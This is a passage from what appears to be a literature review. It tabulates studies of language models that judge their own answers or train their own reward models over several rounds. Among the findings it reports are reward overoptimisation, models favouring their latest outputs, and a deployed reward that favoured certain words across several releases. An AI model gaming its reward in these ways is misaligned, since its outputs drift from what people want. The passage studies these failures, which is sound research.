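| Yuan and colleagues | The model graded its own answers | Human examples and rankings, prompts from another model, stopping decisions based on Claude 2 | 2 | GPT-4, the researchers on 50 prompts, and earlier human rankings |
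| Wang and colleagues | The model graded its own answers and those of its earlier and later versions | Existing prompts, and judging examples from GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2, compared with 4 of the ordinary method | GPT-4o and tests with fixed answers |
| Xu and colleagues | The model graded its own revisions, without training | Worked examples in the instructions | Up to 10 | Automatic measures and one human rater |
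| Africa and Mani | The model revised, scored or selected its own answers | Existing prompts, and fine-tuning that created the faults | 1 | Mostly model judges |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO runs | The latest model's answers always won | Seed examples and fixed prompts | At least 4 | GPT-4o mini |
| Wolf and colleagues | The policy wrote the answers that trained its next reward model | 1,000 verdicts per round from a larger reward model | 4 | The same larger reward model |
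| OpenAI | A reward favoured certain words, and fine-tuning reused the output | User complaints and staff reports | Several releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, by counting words |

Restarting each round from the original model limited the growth of traits in the DPO runs of Roe and colleagues, where nothing corrected the preference for the latest model. It also limited overoptimisation in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, where fresh labels corrected that preference. However, each restart discards what the policy learned before, except for what survives in the data or the reward model.

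Few studies had people evaluate the results. In one, people compared answers to 50 prompts, and in another they checked 50 translations per model, but neither study trained a separate reward model over several rounds. The experiments that did used a larger reward model or task accuracy to evaluate the results, so they don't show whether a reward model that learns repeatedly from model-written answers and model-made labels drifts away from what people want.
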